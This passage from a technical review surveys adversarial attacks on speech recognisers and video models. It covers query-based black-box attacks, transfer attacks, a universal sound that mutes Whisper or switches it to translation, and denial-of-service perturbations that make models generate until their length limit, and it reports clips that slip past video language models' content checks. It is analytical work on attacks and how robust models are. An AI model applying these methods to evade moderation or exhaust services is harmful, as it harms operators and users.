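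A rough comparison on DeepSpeech also shows no clear advantage for forecasting. At about −42 dB, the fixed pattern from Neekhara and colleagues caused a character error rate of 64 per cent, and Neural Voice Camouflage caused 51.4 per cent. But the two tests used different recordings and versions of DeepSpeech, and Neekhara and colleagues counted changes from the model's transcript of the clean audio, not errors against the words spoken.

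*Hearing the Unspoken* treats the offline gradient attack as an upper limit, but the language-model attack exceeded it at every opening length without a delay. An attacker who knows the entire recording can always use the same perturbation as one who knows only the opening, so the true limit must be at least as high as the language-model attack's result. The 40-step gradient attack must therefore have missed better perturbations, and its 14.2 per cent is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the entire recording.

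It is also doubtful that the language model helps by guessing the right words. The researchers trained another version of the generator on wav2vec 2.0's transcript of the coming speech. Without a delay, this version averaged 17.9 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the version that received guesses. If accurate guesses were the cause, the correct words should have worked at least as well. The text clearly helped in that setting, but it might do so through the transcript of the opening or by making the generator easier to train. The paper does not report a version with random words in place of the guess, which would help to separate these explanations.

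### From one recogniser to another

A live attacker often won't know which recogniser is in use. *Hearing the Unspoken* examines this case by computing perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 and testing them on two other models. On HuBERT, a similar model that also uses CTC, the word error rate rose from about 2 to 11.3 per cent on average, and to 19.1 per cent in the attack's best case. The fixed pattern produced an average error rate of 8.5 per cent and was the weaker attack in 10 of 12 settings. Perturbations computed on HuBERT caused an average error rate of 8.4 per cent on wav2vec 2.0.

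The attacks had almost no effect on the small version of Whisper. Its word error rate was about 4 per cent without an attack, and averaged 4.4 per cent with the language-model attack and 4.6 per cent with the fixed pattern. Using the actual transcript instead of the guessed one, or computing the perturbation on HuBERT, made no real difference.

The paper suggests several reasons for this. Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage, and its encoder has access to the clean sound on both sides of the 3-second window. It also starts from log-mel features, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT read the waveform directly. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. It also doesn't show that Whisper withstands forecasts in general, because the generator was never trained on Whisper.

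The choice of training speech mattered less. A generator trained on audiobooks worked about as well on Common Voice recordings as one trained on Common Voice itself, except with the longest opening, where it did better. The Common Voice recordings were an easier target because the recogniser got 26 per cent of their words wrong even without an attack.

None of the speech experiments attacked a streaming transducer. The attacks ran under live or simulated live conditions, but the recogniser could use the complete recording. A transducer that has to finalise a word before it receives the sound that follows might recover less easily from an attack.

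### Interference as protection for the speaker

Chiquier and colleagues designed their system for people who do not want nearby devices to transcribe them. The speaker runs the attack against a recogniser that someone else has set up to eavesdrop. Ultrasonic jammers have the same purpose, but a microphone can filter out the narrow band of frequencies they use, whereas the camouflage overlaps with the speech.

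People in the room can still understand each other. Volunteers who transcribed the recordings by hand made only 4 per cent more errors with the camouflage than without it. The camouflage therefore offers almost no protection from a person who listens to the recording. It can prevent only automatic transcription, which matters if the eavesdropper has too many recordings to listen to.

Common short words such as "the" and "they" were the hardest for the camouflage to disrupt, while longer words were generally easier. Failing to disrupt the common words matters less, because they reveal little about what somebody said.

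Chiquier and colleagues prefer a forecast to a fixed pattern partly because an eavesdropper who knows a fixed pattern could subtract it from the recording. They do not test this subtraction, and echoes in a room would make it harder by changing the pattern before it reaches the microphone. But the eavesdropper has plenty of time to try, while the speaker has to produce the interference immediately.

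The eavesdropper can also run the recording through several recognisers and keep the most plausible transcript. The transfer tests suggest that this could defeat interference computed on a single type of model, since Whisper gave almost normal transcripts of speech that wav2vec 2.0 got wrong. The speaker would get no warning that the interference had failed. Chiquier and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on the system where it doesn't work, and that they have not tested it on other languages or on people with speech impediments.

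## Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Most of the live attacks relied on a recogniser's gradient while the attacker prepared them. A commercial speech service or video filter rarely allows this. It runs on a company's own servers, where an outsider can upload a file and read the answer but cannot inspect the weights. What this attacker can do depends on what the model returns:

- With scores, the attacker gets a probability along with the label or text. They can tell whether a small change helped even if the answer stayed the same.
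- With final answers only, the attacker gets the label or text alone. They learn something only when a change tips it into a different one.
- With no queries, the attacker cannot try anything on the target. They compute the perturbation on another model and rely on transfer.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who gets scores can measure a slope instead of calculating it. They raise one input value by a small amount h, query the model again and divide the change in the loss by h:

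∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + h · eᵢ) − J(x)] / h,

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. This method, called finite differences, takes one query for every value in the input, plus one for the original clip.

A clip of 16 frames, each 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, contains 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values. Estimating a single gradient by changing one value at a time therefore takes 602,113 queries, including one for the unchanged clip. At ten queries per second, this takes almost 17 hours, and an attack with ten gradient steps would take a week. By comparison, one second of sound at 16 kHz has only 16,000 values.

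Attackers save queries by changing all the values at once in random directions. Natural evolution strategies (NES), a common method of this type, tests each random direction u forwards and backwards:

∇J ≈ (1/n) · Σ [J(x + σuₖ) − J(x − σuₖ)] / (2σ) · uₖ,

where n is the number of directions and σ the size of the test step. Suppose an input has two values and the loss rises by 3 per unit of the first and 1 per unit of the second. Along the direction (1, 1) the slope is 4, and along (1, −1) it is 2. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (4, 4) and (2, −2), and their average is (3, 1), the true gradient.

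Two directions are enough here because there are only two values. With 24 random directions and 602,112 values, the estimate is almost at a right angle to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is about √(24/602,112) ≈ 0.006, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. A small step along the estimate raises the loss by about 0.6 per cent as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Each estimate takes 48 queries, and the attacker makes up for its poor accuracy by taking many steps.

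### Starting directions from image models

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, reduced the number of values to estimate. Their attack, V-BAD, uses image classifiers that anyone can download to suggest a pattern for each frame, and spends its queries on correcting that pattern. Each step has four parts:

1. The attacker computes how to change each frame so that the image classifiers' internal features move towards random noise or, in a targeted attack, towards the features of a clip from the target class. They keep only the signs.
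2. They divide each frame into 8 by 8 patches.
3. They use 48 queries to the video model and NES to estimate one weight per patch, which may be negative.
4. They multiply each patch of the pattern by its weight, move the clip a small step in that direction, and cut back any change above the limit.

Each patch covers 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, so the attack has to estimate 1,024 weights for the 16-frame clip instead of 602,112 values.

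Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the top label and its probability. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore sees the target's probability only while the target is the top label. Their attack starts from a clip that already belongs to the target class and gradually changes it to be closer to the original clip, keeping the target as the top label throughout.

The table compares mean query counts with those of an NES attack that estimates every value separately. The limit was 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13 levels out of 255.

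| Model and dataset | Untargeted, V-BAD | Untargeted, every value | Targeted, V-BAD | Targeted, every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF101 | 3,642 | 11,571 | 60,687 | 104,986 |
| I3D, HMDB51 | 1,152 | 4,162 | 34,260 | 62,744 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 3,167 | 54,528 | 84,380 |
| CNN with LSTM, UCF101 | 784 | 12,628 | 84,294 | 159,723 |
| CNN with LSTM, HMDB51 | 197 | 1,013 | 44,944 | 72,697 |
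| CNN with LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 293 | 1,480 | 70,897 | 117,368 |

V-BAD succeeded in every untargeted attack and in at least 93.1 per cent of targeted ones. The means exclude attacks that did not succeed within 300,000 queries, which makes the weaker method look better than it is. On UCF101, the value-by-value attack made the LSTM model output the chosen label in only 60.4 per cent of cases.

V-BAD needed fewer queries against the recurrent LSTM model than against I3D for an untargeted attack, but more for a targeted one. Jiang and colleagues attribute the targeted result to the LSTM model's lower accuracy, which they think makes it harder to steer to a particular label. They also suggest that the image models' patterns transfer better to the LSTM model because it processes each frame with a similar image network. Neither explanation involves memory, so the comparison gives little evidence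 about whether recurrence itself makes a model easier to attack.

### Does an attack on an image model carry over to video?

Jiang and colleagues also measured how closely the patterns from the image models matched the video model's true gradient. Before correction, the average cosine was −0.00027, no better than a random pattern. After correction it was 0.0047, compared with 0.0030 for the value-by-value estimate.

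A pattern unrelated to the gradient can save queries, possibly because it fits the gradient in some patches and is its exact opposite in others, so the two cancel out in the average. A negative weight reverses the opposite patches so that they fit too. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure the fit within patches, but their comparison of patch shapes supports this explanation. When they assigned pixels to groups at random instead of using square patches, the mean number of queries rose from 49,797 to 77,881, presumably because this broke up the local patterns.

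In the same test, on 20 classes from UCF101, the researchers replaced the image models' pattern with one that raised every pixel equally. Only 70 per cent of attacks then succeeded, compared with 100 per cent using the image models' pattern, though the successful ones took about as many queries (51,786). The image models' pattern therefore mainly helped the attack avoid getting stuck.

These experiments show that image models can guide an attack on a video model when the attacker can also query the video model. They give no success rate for perturbations computed on an image model and used without correction. The near-zero cosine suggests that V-BAD's patterns would do badly on their own, although an attack designed for direct transfer might do better.

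### Searching for key frames and salient regions

In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the number of queries by perturbing only parts of the clip. They built on Opt-attack, an earlier attack on image models that needs only the model's predicted labels. A different Wei led the 2018 sparse attack.

Opt-attack replaces the missing score with the distance at which the label changes. The attacker moves the original clip towards one from another class until the label changes, and locates that point by repeatedly halving the interval. If the label is right at distance 0 and wrong at distance 64, the attacker tests 32, then 16 or 48, and after six tests knows the distance to within 1.

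This distance g depends on the direction θ in which the attacker moves, and it changes gradually even though the label jumps. The attacker can therefore estimate its slope from random changes u to the direction:

ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u,

with β = 0.005. They average 20 such estimates and turn θ towards a shorter distance. Each estimate requires a new search for the boundary, so at ten queries per search, one step costs about 200 queries.

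Wei and colleagues choose the frames before this optimisation begins. They take the clip from the other class, put back one original frame at a time and query the model. If the model still gives the wrong label a high probability, that frame matters little to the attack. Starting with the least important frame, they remove the perturbation frame by frame as long as the label stays wrong and the average perturbation stays below a set limit. Above the limit, they remove a frame's perturbation only if this lowers the average. The ranking uses the model's probability, so the complete attack needs scores even though Opt-attack doesn't.

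They also use a standard program to find visually salient regions, usually the foreground, and perturb only those. The target models are C3D, which uses 3D convolutions, and LRCN, which combines a CNN with an LSTM. The table gives the median number of queries on UCF101, where every attack succeeded.

| Attack | Opt-attack | Frame selection only | Frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, untargeted | 17,997.5 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
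| LRCN, untargeted | 12,359.5 | 14,713.5 | 8,421.5 |
| C3D, targeted | 207,944.5 | 313,229 | 167,217 |
| LRCN, targeted | 445,279 | 566,719 | 399,655 |

Together, the two restrictions reduced the number of queries in untargeted attacks by 28 per cent for C3D and 32 per cent for LRCN, and in targeted attacks by 20 and 10 per cent. The paper claims a reduction of more than 28 per cent for untargeted attacks on both datasets, but the reduction calculated from its figures for C3D on HMDB51 (14,509.5 and 10,616) is 26.8 per cent.

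Frame selection alone often increased the number of queries needed. The median rose by 19 per cent for the untargeted attack on LRCN, and by 51 and 27 per cent for the targeted attacks on C3D and LRCN. In targeted attacks, searching for the frames took 39.75 per cent of the queries. If this share applies equally to both models, the remaining optimisation needed fewer queries than an attack without frame selection, but the search used more queries than this saved.

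The "key frames" also made up most of each clip. In the untargeted attacks with frame selection only, the perturbation covered about 13 of the 16 frames, because the attack limited the average perturbation. When Wei and colleagues removed this limit in a trial on 30 clips, the attack needed only 2.6 frames on average and the median number of queries fell from 16,085 to 14,382, but the perturbation in those frames was about twice as strong. Hwang and colleagues showed that a white-box attacker can fool a video model through a single frame, but a black-box attacker needs queries to find that frame.

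Most of the saving in queries came from the salient regions, but in targeted attacks it came with larger perturbations. On HMDB51, the targeted attack on LRCN took 8 per cent fewer queries than Opt-attack, but the mean perturbation rose from 3.9 to 12.8 levels. Wei and colleagues suggest that the salient parts of the original clip may contribute little to the target class. For example, a person in the foreground matters to the label "juggling", but the region they occupy may be a poor place to add evidence of swimming.

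These medians cannot be compared with the means for V-BAD, because V-BAD stops as soon as it gets a wrong label within its limit, while Opt-attack keeps reducing the perturbation after it succeeds.

### Genetic search for speech

Early black-box attacks on speech did without gradient estimates. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered recordings and improves it by selection:

1. The attacker makes many copies of the recording and adds different faint noise to each.
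2. They submit every copy and score it by how probable the target answer has become.
3. They combine pairs of high-scoring copies, taking some samples from one and the rest from the other.
4. They add a few random changes and repeat the process until the model returns the target or the attacker runs out of attempts.

Zhan and colleagues report that Alzantot and colleagues achieved an 87 per cent success rate with this method in 2018, and that 89 per cent of listeners' answers still matched the original audio. The attack changed only the lowest bits of each sample to keep the noise faint. Changing only the lowest eight bits of a 16-bit sample, for example, moves it by at most 255, or 0.8 per cent of full scale.

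An 87 per cent success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the target. When a model chooses among a few spoken commands, the attacker only has to raise the probability of one of them. The model that Gong and colleagues attacked, for example, could output just ten words. A full sentence, by contrast, is so improbable at first that almost all copies in the population score equally badly, so their scores give no basis for selecting among them.

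The search can also get stuck on a copy that no small change improves. In 2019, Taori and colleagues modified the random changes to avoid this, with a technique they called momentum mutation. Khare and colleagues scored each copy on both its transcript and how similar it sounded to the original, and tested their attack on DeepSpeech and Kaldi. Du and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, in which each candidate moves towards the best version it has found so far and the best version in the whole group.

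### When the model returns only text

Without probabilities, an attacker can score a recording by how many characters separate its transcript from the target. If the target is "open the door", the transcript "open a door" is three character changes away and "open her door" is two. The attacker would keep the second recording, although its sound may not be closer to producing the target. Most small changes also leave the transcript unchanged, so many queries return no information.

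In 2021, Zheng and colleagues designed an attack on commercial speech platforms for an attacker with what they call minimal information. According to Zhan and colleagues, the attack combines cooperative co-evolution with CMA-ES. Cooperative co-evolution divides a large problem into groups of values and improves one group at a time. CMA-ES tracks which random changes have worked together and generates more like them. Zhan and colleagues conclude that evolutionary attacks are strong but still need many queries.

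An attacker can also use the answers to train a substitute, a local model that imitates the target. *Devil's Whisper* (2020), by Yuxuan Chen and colleagues, used Kaldi as a base model and trained a smaller substitute on a limited set of answers from the target. The attack then computed its perturbations on both local models. Zhan and colleagues say that substitute attacks take tens of thousands of queries, which they consider easy for a company to detect.

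### Fooling a video model without any queries

A transfer attack avoids this exposure because the attacker submits only the finished video, and only once. In earlier tests on video models, attacks transferred well between recurrent models, but attacks that appended frames transferred inconsistently.

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses no optimisation. It takes an unrelated video, called the attack video, and finds the frame with the most motion by averaging the optical flow. It then runs guided backpropagation, which shows which pixels in a frame support a network's decision by computing gradients as usual but discarding negative values on the way back. The result looks like a sharp outline of the moving subject, and the attack adds this same outline faintly to every frame of the target clip.

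On UCF101, using the frame with the most motion gave success rates of 70 per cent for C3D and 74 per cent for I3D, compared with 53 and 57 per cent for a random frame. Using outlines from every frame of the attack video gave 65 and 70 per cent. Because the attack adds one pattern to the whole clip, it works no matter which frames the model samples.

FeatureFool made the two classifiers misclassify 70 to 74 per cent of clips across UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400. Each rate was measured on 100 clips, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. A query-based attack that overlays scrolling comments did slightly better in three of the six comparisons, but needed between 3,000 and 5,100 queries per clip.

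A "zero-query" attacker may still know something about the target. The 70 to 74 per cent rate applies when the outline comes from a network with the same architecture and training dataset as the target. The rate was 64 to 68 per cent with the other architecture and the same dataset, and 64 to 70 per cent with the same architecture and another dataset. These small drops are good evidence for transfer between C3D and I3D. But both are older convolutional models, and neither comparison changed the architecture and the dataset at once, as a real attacker would often have to.

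The perturbation is also fairly strong. Tang and colleagues report signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 to 30.2 dB, which correspond to a typical change of 8 to 9.5 levels out of 255 in every frame. They describe the perturbation as barely perceptible, based on computed quality measures and sample images.

They also added the outlines to 60 clips of violence, crime or pornography and asked two video language models whether the clips contained such material. VideoLLaMA2 missed it in 76 per cent of them and ShareGPT4Video in 71 per cent. The models could evidently recognise the material in most of these clips, because they missed only 11 to 13 per cent under the weakest attack in the comparison. But a yes-or-no answer is easy to change, and the result doesn't show that an attacker who doesn't query the models could make them describe a particular false event.

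### Do targeted audio examples transfer?

Researchers disagree about how well perturbations transfer between speech models. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) reviewed the attacks published up to then and found that most papers using gradients had not tested transfer, while those that did mostly reported failure. They contrast this with image models, where transfer is a standard basis for black-box attacks.

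Their finding concerns perturbations that an attacker optimises on one model. Attacks that use simple signal processing do transfer between models, according to the same review. An attack that Abdullah and colleagues published in 2021 breaks a recording into components, such as its frequencies, adjusts those on one side of a threshold, and rebuilds the recording. It doesn't exploit any one network's weights, so changing the target weakens it less. But an attacker using this kind of method can't choose what the altered transcript says, and Zhan and colleagues describe its success rate as low.

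*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes the explanation for the failures. It reads Abdullah and colleagues as saying that transfer depends mainly on how similar the two models are in architecture, settings and training data. It argues that the robustness of the perturbation may matter more, and that the failed examples may have been overfitted to DeepSpeech. As evidence, it cites *CommanderSong*, whose perturbations were optimised with added random noise and also worked on iFLYTEK's recogniser.

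The robustness argument fits the fragility of Carlini and Wagner's examples. Faint noise could undo them, and replacing the whole model is a much larger disturbance. *CommanderSong* is weaker support because only some of its commands carried over, and Zhan and colleagues call the success of this kind of transfer erratic and usually very low. The two explanations are compatible. A perturbation with a wide safety margin can survive moderate differences between models, but only if the second model responds to the same features.

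*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) challenges this finding and claims targeted examples that transfer between self-supervised recognisers. These models, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, first learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech, usually by filling in hidden stretches of sound, and then learn to transcribe. If two models learn similar features in the first stage, a perturbation that exploits those features could work on both. Transfer would then depend on how developers train a model rather than on speech recognition in general. The untargeted attacks in the 2026 forecasting study fit this explanation, since they partly transferred from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT but hardly affected Whisper.

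Targeted and untargeted results differ so much partly because a targeted attack succeeds only if every word transfers, while an untargeted attack is measured by the share of words it spoils. If each word of a five-word target sentence carries over to the second model with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, the complete sentence appears in only 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of cases. An untargeted attack with the same probability of spoiling each word produces a word error rate of 60 per cent.

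### From a public recogniser to its private versions

Many organisations download a public recogniser, fine-tune it (continue its training) on their own recordings, and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* tests whether this privacy protects them. The attacker computes an untargeted perturbation on the public model and never queries the private one.

The test covered Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, so their average amplitude was at most about 1/22 of the speech's. The table shows word error rates for Polish, in per cent.

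| Model | Public, clean | Public, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.3 | 118.1 | 9.6 | 86.7 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 13.4 | 128.0 | 9.6 | 68.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0, multilingual | 18.8 | 102.0 | 12.2 | 86.2 |
| MMS-1B | 12.9 | 104.7 | 8.9 | 84.0 |

Across the three languages, the attack raised the average error rate of the fine-tuned models from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. The public models averaged 136 per cent under attack, so fine-tuning weakened the attack, but the transcripts were still useless. The attack still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

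This result is much stronger than the transfer between separately trained recognisers in the forecasting study, and it includes Whisper, which was resistant in that study. This is probably because a fine-tuned model starts with the public model's weights and keeps its architecture, so it likely has many of the same weaknesses. Unlike in the forecasting study, the attacker also had the complete recording and altered all of it. The result therefore doesn't show that perturbations from Whisper would fool an unrelated recogniser.

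When Whisper made errors, its decoder often repeated itself or wrote fluent sentences unrelated to the recording. It transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. The CTC models mostly garbled or dropped words, or split one word into several meaningless fragments. Fluent errors are more dangerous because a reader can't detect them from the transcript alone.

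*TransferBreaker* also measures how much each additional piece of knowledge helps the attacker. The targets in this test were fine-tuned models that the researchers had trained to resist perturbations from the public model. An attacker who knows this training procedure can apply it to other recordings and compute the perturbation on the resulting copy. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

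| What the attacker uses | Whisper medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 32.7 |
| Copy trained on other speech | 44.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Copy trained on the same speech | 48.6 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| The target's own weights | 57.5 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

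Knowing the training procedure helped far more than having the private recordings, which added only about 5 percentage points. Even a copy trained identically except for the random numbers was 8 to 9 points less effective than the target's own weights. The researchers ran each setting once, so small differences between neighbouring rows could be partly chance, although the order is the same in all four columns.

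None of these attacks was designed to produce a chosen sentence. The 2026 results show that an attacker with a public model can ruin the transcripts of private models derived from it, but whether the attacker could also control the wording of those transcripts is untested.

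## Shortening, lengthening or redirecting generated text

The attacks on fine-tuned copies of Whisper ruined the transcripts but did not control their wording. An attacker who wants more control doesn't always have to force a whole sentence. If a model generates text token by token, changing when it stops can be enough.

Such a model gives a text of L tokens the probability

Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | s, x) · Pr(y₂ | s, y₁, x) · … · Pr(end | s, y₁, …, y_L, x),

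where x is the recording or video and s stands for the tokens that come before the text. In Whisper, s sets the language and the task. In a video language model, it contains the user's question. The end token competes with every other token at every step, so the text can stop anywhere.

Suppose each word of "turn off the light" is one token. The model makes five choices, one for each word and one to end the text. An attacker has to control all five to get a different four-word sentence, but only the first to get an empty transcript. To keep the model writing, the attacker has to keep it from choosing the end token until the text reaches the software's length limit, which may be hundreds of tokens. This gets easier once the model starts to repeat itself, because the preceding text is then almost the same at each step and the model tends to make the same choice again.

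A CTC recogniser has no end-of-text token, so Carlini and Wagner had to make a blank or a space the most probable label in every frame to get an empty transcript from DeepSpeech.

### Muting Whisper with a short sound

In 2024, Vyas Raina and colleagues designed a universal sound that makes Whisper end its transcript before the first word. It lasts 0.64 seconds, and the attacker plays it just before the speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* gives their objective, which is to find the sound a that maximises

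Σ log Pr(y₁ = end | s, a ⊕ xᵢ),

where a ⊕ xᵢ is the sound followed by training recording i. They kept every sample of the sound within 0.02, or 2 per cent of full scale.

The attack leaves the speech unchanged, which makes it easy to reuse on new recordings. But it gets little benefit from masking, because most of the 0.64 seconds has no speech close enough to mask it.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* repeated the attack on recorded talks with two small English-only versions of Whisper. The sound produced an empty transcript for 93.3 per cent of test recordings with the tiny version and 94.3 per cent with the small one. The attack still worked well on both when the sound's amplitude limit was reduced from 0.02 to about 0.005, which makes it 12 dB quieter, and when the sound was shortened to about 0.4 seconds. Inserting the sound up to a second later made it less effective. There was no listening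 test, so it is unknown whether people would notice the quieter version.

A sound computed on one version did not work on the other. At the lower limit, a sound computed on the small version emptied 94.8 per cent of its transcripts but none of the tiny version's. A sound computed on the tiny version emptied 80.4 per cent of its transcripts but none of the small version's. In both cases, the word error rate on the other version stayed at 33 to 35 per cent, about the same as without an attack. An attacker would need to know which version is in use, or play several sounds in turn.

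### Allowing a few words through

The same paper tried a less strict goal, called partial suppression. The attacker raises the end token's average log-probability over the first few tokens, rather than requiring it to come first. A transcript that stops after two words is almost as useless as an empty one, and the looser goal might allow a quieter sound. Judging by word error rates, the amplitude limit could fall to about 0.00125, or the sound's length to 0.3 seconds.

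The main comparison of the two goals contains an error. For partial suppression on the small version, it lists 99.5 per cent of transcripts as empty but gives an average transcript length of 123, the same as without an attack. For the tiny version, it lists no empty transcripts but gives an average length of 1.8. The two figures for empty transcripts are probably swapped.

A separate test supports this reading. Partial suppression, the looser goal, emptied 97.9 per cent of the tiny version's transcripts, compared with 80.4 per cent for the strict goal. It did much worse on the small version, where it emptied only 22.5 per cent and the optimisation had not converged. The paper calls partial suppression the better attack, but only the results on the tiny version support this, and most of the experiments ran only once.

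### From transcription to translation

The operator sets the token in s that selects transcription or translation, and the attacker cannot change it. PromptLayer's *Hacking Whisper* (2024) summarises research by Raina and Mark Gales in which a particular sound overrides this setting.

An attacker can search for such a sound using the ordinary loss over tokens. The target for each training recording is the text Whisper produces when set to translate. Because these targets differ between recordings, the sound has to change how the decoder handles the speech that follows, rather than force fixed words.

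The result is harder to recognise as an attack than an empty transcript, because Whisper writes a fluent English translation of the speech. A person expecting French would notice, but a program searching the transcripts for French keywords would find none. The attack is useless against English-only versions of Whisper, which do not translate.

### Delaying the end of a transcript

The opposite aim is to keep the model generating text so that it wastes computing time. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service slow or unavailable. *SlothSpeech* (Haque, Shah and colleagues, 2023) applies it to three speech recognisers that generate text token by token. Its loss is designed to lower the end token's score at every step and, at the last step, where the end token had the highest score, to also raise the score of the second-highest token. A penalty on the size of the perturbation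 keeps it small.

The table shows average results on LibriSpeech after 100 optimisation steps, with a limit of 1,001 tokens.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens under attack | Seconds before | Seconds under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text | 22.2 | 1,001 | 0.22 | 8.72 |
| Speech2Text2 | 24.4 | 152.5 | 0.57 | 10.72 |
| Whisper | 23.0 | 42.8 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The headline claim of a 40-fold delay comes from Speech2Text, which generated text up to the length limit on every attacked recording. The model sometimes had trouble stopping even without the attack. On another dataset, at least one unaltered recording made it write 1,001 tokens, and on a third, random noise had the same effect.

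Whisper was far more resistant. Its transcripts grew by 70 to 87 per cent across the three datasets, and its delay by 60 to 69 per cent. The attack would be a nuisance to a company that pays for computing, but a quarter of a second would hardly make a voice assistant unusable.

The times for Speech2Text2 are less reliable. A second version of the attack, which penalised the largest change to any sample, produced 429.6 tokens instead of 152.5, but the average delay was almost identical. Haque and colleagues do not explain why the extra tokens added so little delay.

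### A patch that prolongs answers about video

Video language models answer some questions with a single word, so an attacker who lengthens the answer can cause far more delay. In *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker covers a small square in the corner of every frame with one fixed pattern, so the attack works whichever frames the model samples.

The attacker computes this universal patch from the model's gradients on a set of training videos. The loss has three parts:

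1. The first raises the probability of a long, repetitive target text, with extra weight on its opening tokens.
2. The second lowers the probability that the answer begins with "Yes", "No" or the end token.
3. The third lowers the probability of the end token over the first few steps.

The tests used yes-or-no questions about two collections of dashboard-camera videos, BDDX and D²-City, and a general collection, VideoSimpleQA. The software cut answers off at 512 tokens. The table's last two columns compare the ratio of the average token counts with the ratio the paper reports.

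| Videos | Model | Tokens, before and after | Seconds, before and after | Ratio of averages | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28.40 → 333.50 | 1.12 → 9.38 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL | 2.00 → 394.60 | 0.16 → 15.57 | 197.3 | 197.3 |
| BDDX | Video-LLaVA | 2.00 → 411.45 | 0.38 → 11.47 | 205.7 | 205.7 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89.40 → 352.15 | 2.72 → 9.69 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
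| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL | 28.95 → 169.55 | 1.22 → 6.86 | 5.9 | 30.6 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA | 30.65 → 462.55 | 1.05 → 12.67 | 15.1 | 17.9 |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3.00 → 163.80 | 0.70 → 4.90 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL | 2.00 → 254.80 | 0.73 → 10.66 | 127.4 | 127.4 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA | 2.00 → 233.60 | 0.38 → 6.64 | 116.8 | 116.8 |

The two ratios agree only where the unattacked answers averaged exactly two or three tokens. Elsewhere the reported ratio is higher, probably because Tang and colleagues calculated a ratio for each video and then averaged them. Suppose two answers have 2 and 58 tokens before the attack and 460 each afterwards. The average length rises from 30 to 460 tokens, a ratio of 15.3, but the separate ratios are 230 and 7.9, which average 119. A few very short answers can therefore dominate the reported figure. The ratio of averages gives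 a better idea of the total extra work.

The paper also incorrectly reports that the attack on Qwen3-VL increased the response time 15.5 times on BDDX. The attack added 15.4 seconds, raising the response time from 0.16 to 15.57 seconds, or about 97 times the original.

### How dependable is the patch?

All nine combinations show a large effect, but its size varies between experiments that should agree. For Qwen3-VL on BDDX, the output is 394.6 tokens in the main test, 172.6 with the default setting in a comparison of design choices, and 487.3 in a test of output randomness. LLaVA-NeXT-Video produced 486.6 tokens on D²-City with a patch trained on BDDX, about three times as many as in the main test with a patch trained on D²-City itself.

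The patch did not transfer to very different videos. On VideoSimpleQA, the model's answers averaged 63 tokens with the BDDX patch, compared with 89.4 without an attack.

Choosing tokens more randomly did not shorten the answers. At the most random setting, Qwen3-VL wrote 511.5 tokens on average, almost exactly the limit. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of the end token at each step would have lowered the average to about 400. The attack must therefore have made the end token extremely unlikely throughout the answer, although its loss covers only the beginning.

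Tang and colleagues describe the attack as imperceptible, but the patch replaces part of the picture and is 96 pixels wide by default. When they added faint noise instead of replacing the pixels, the answer stayed at two tokens. Earlier attacks for still images also had little effect in their tests, which they attribute to the way video models combine frames. But those attacks also used faint noise, so the comparison mostly shows that a visible patch works better than faint noise.

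They also simulated a car whose model must answer one question about the road before it starts the next. If each answer takes 4.9 seconds and a new question arrives every second, the first answer comes 4.9 seconds after its question, the second 8.8 seconds after and the third 12.7. A driver needs about 2.7 seconds to take back control, so a warning could come too late. This danger arises only if the system allows hundreds of tokens for a yes-or-no answer and makes every later question wait.

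### A new kind of attack or an old one with a new target?

Muting uses the ordinary loss for a targeted attack on a token-by-token model, with the end token as the whole target text. Olivier and Raj used the same loss, with extra weight on the first token, to make Whisper output a chosen sentence. Muting puts all the weight on the first token because the target has no others.

VIDDoS is also closer to an ordinary targeted attack than its purpose suggests. Removing the third part of the loss, which suppresses the end token, shortened the answer only from 172.6 to 169.2 tokens. With the repetitive target text alone, the answer fell to 58.2 tokens. The target text and the penalty on short openings therefore accounted for nearly all of the answer's length. Suppressing the end token can matter more in other models, though. When Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) attacked speech language models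 in *Never Stop Speaking*, leaving out the end-token loss reduced the success rate from 84 to 12 per cent.

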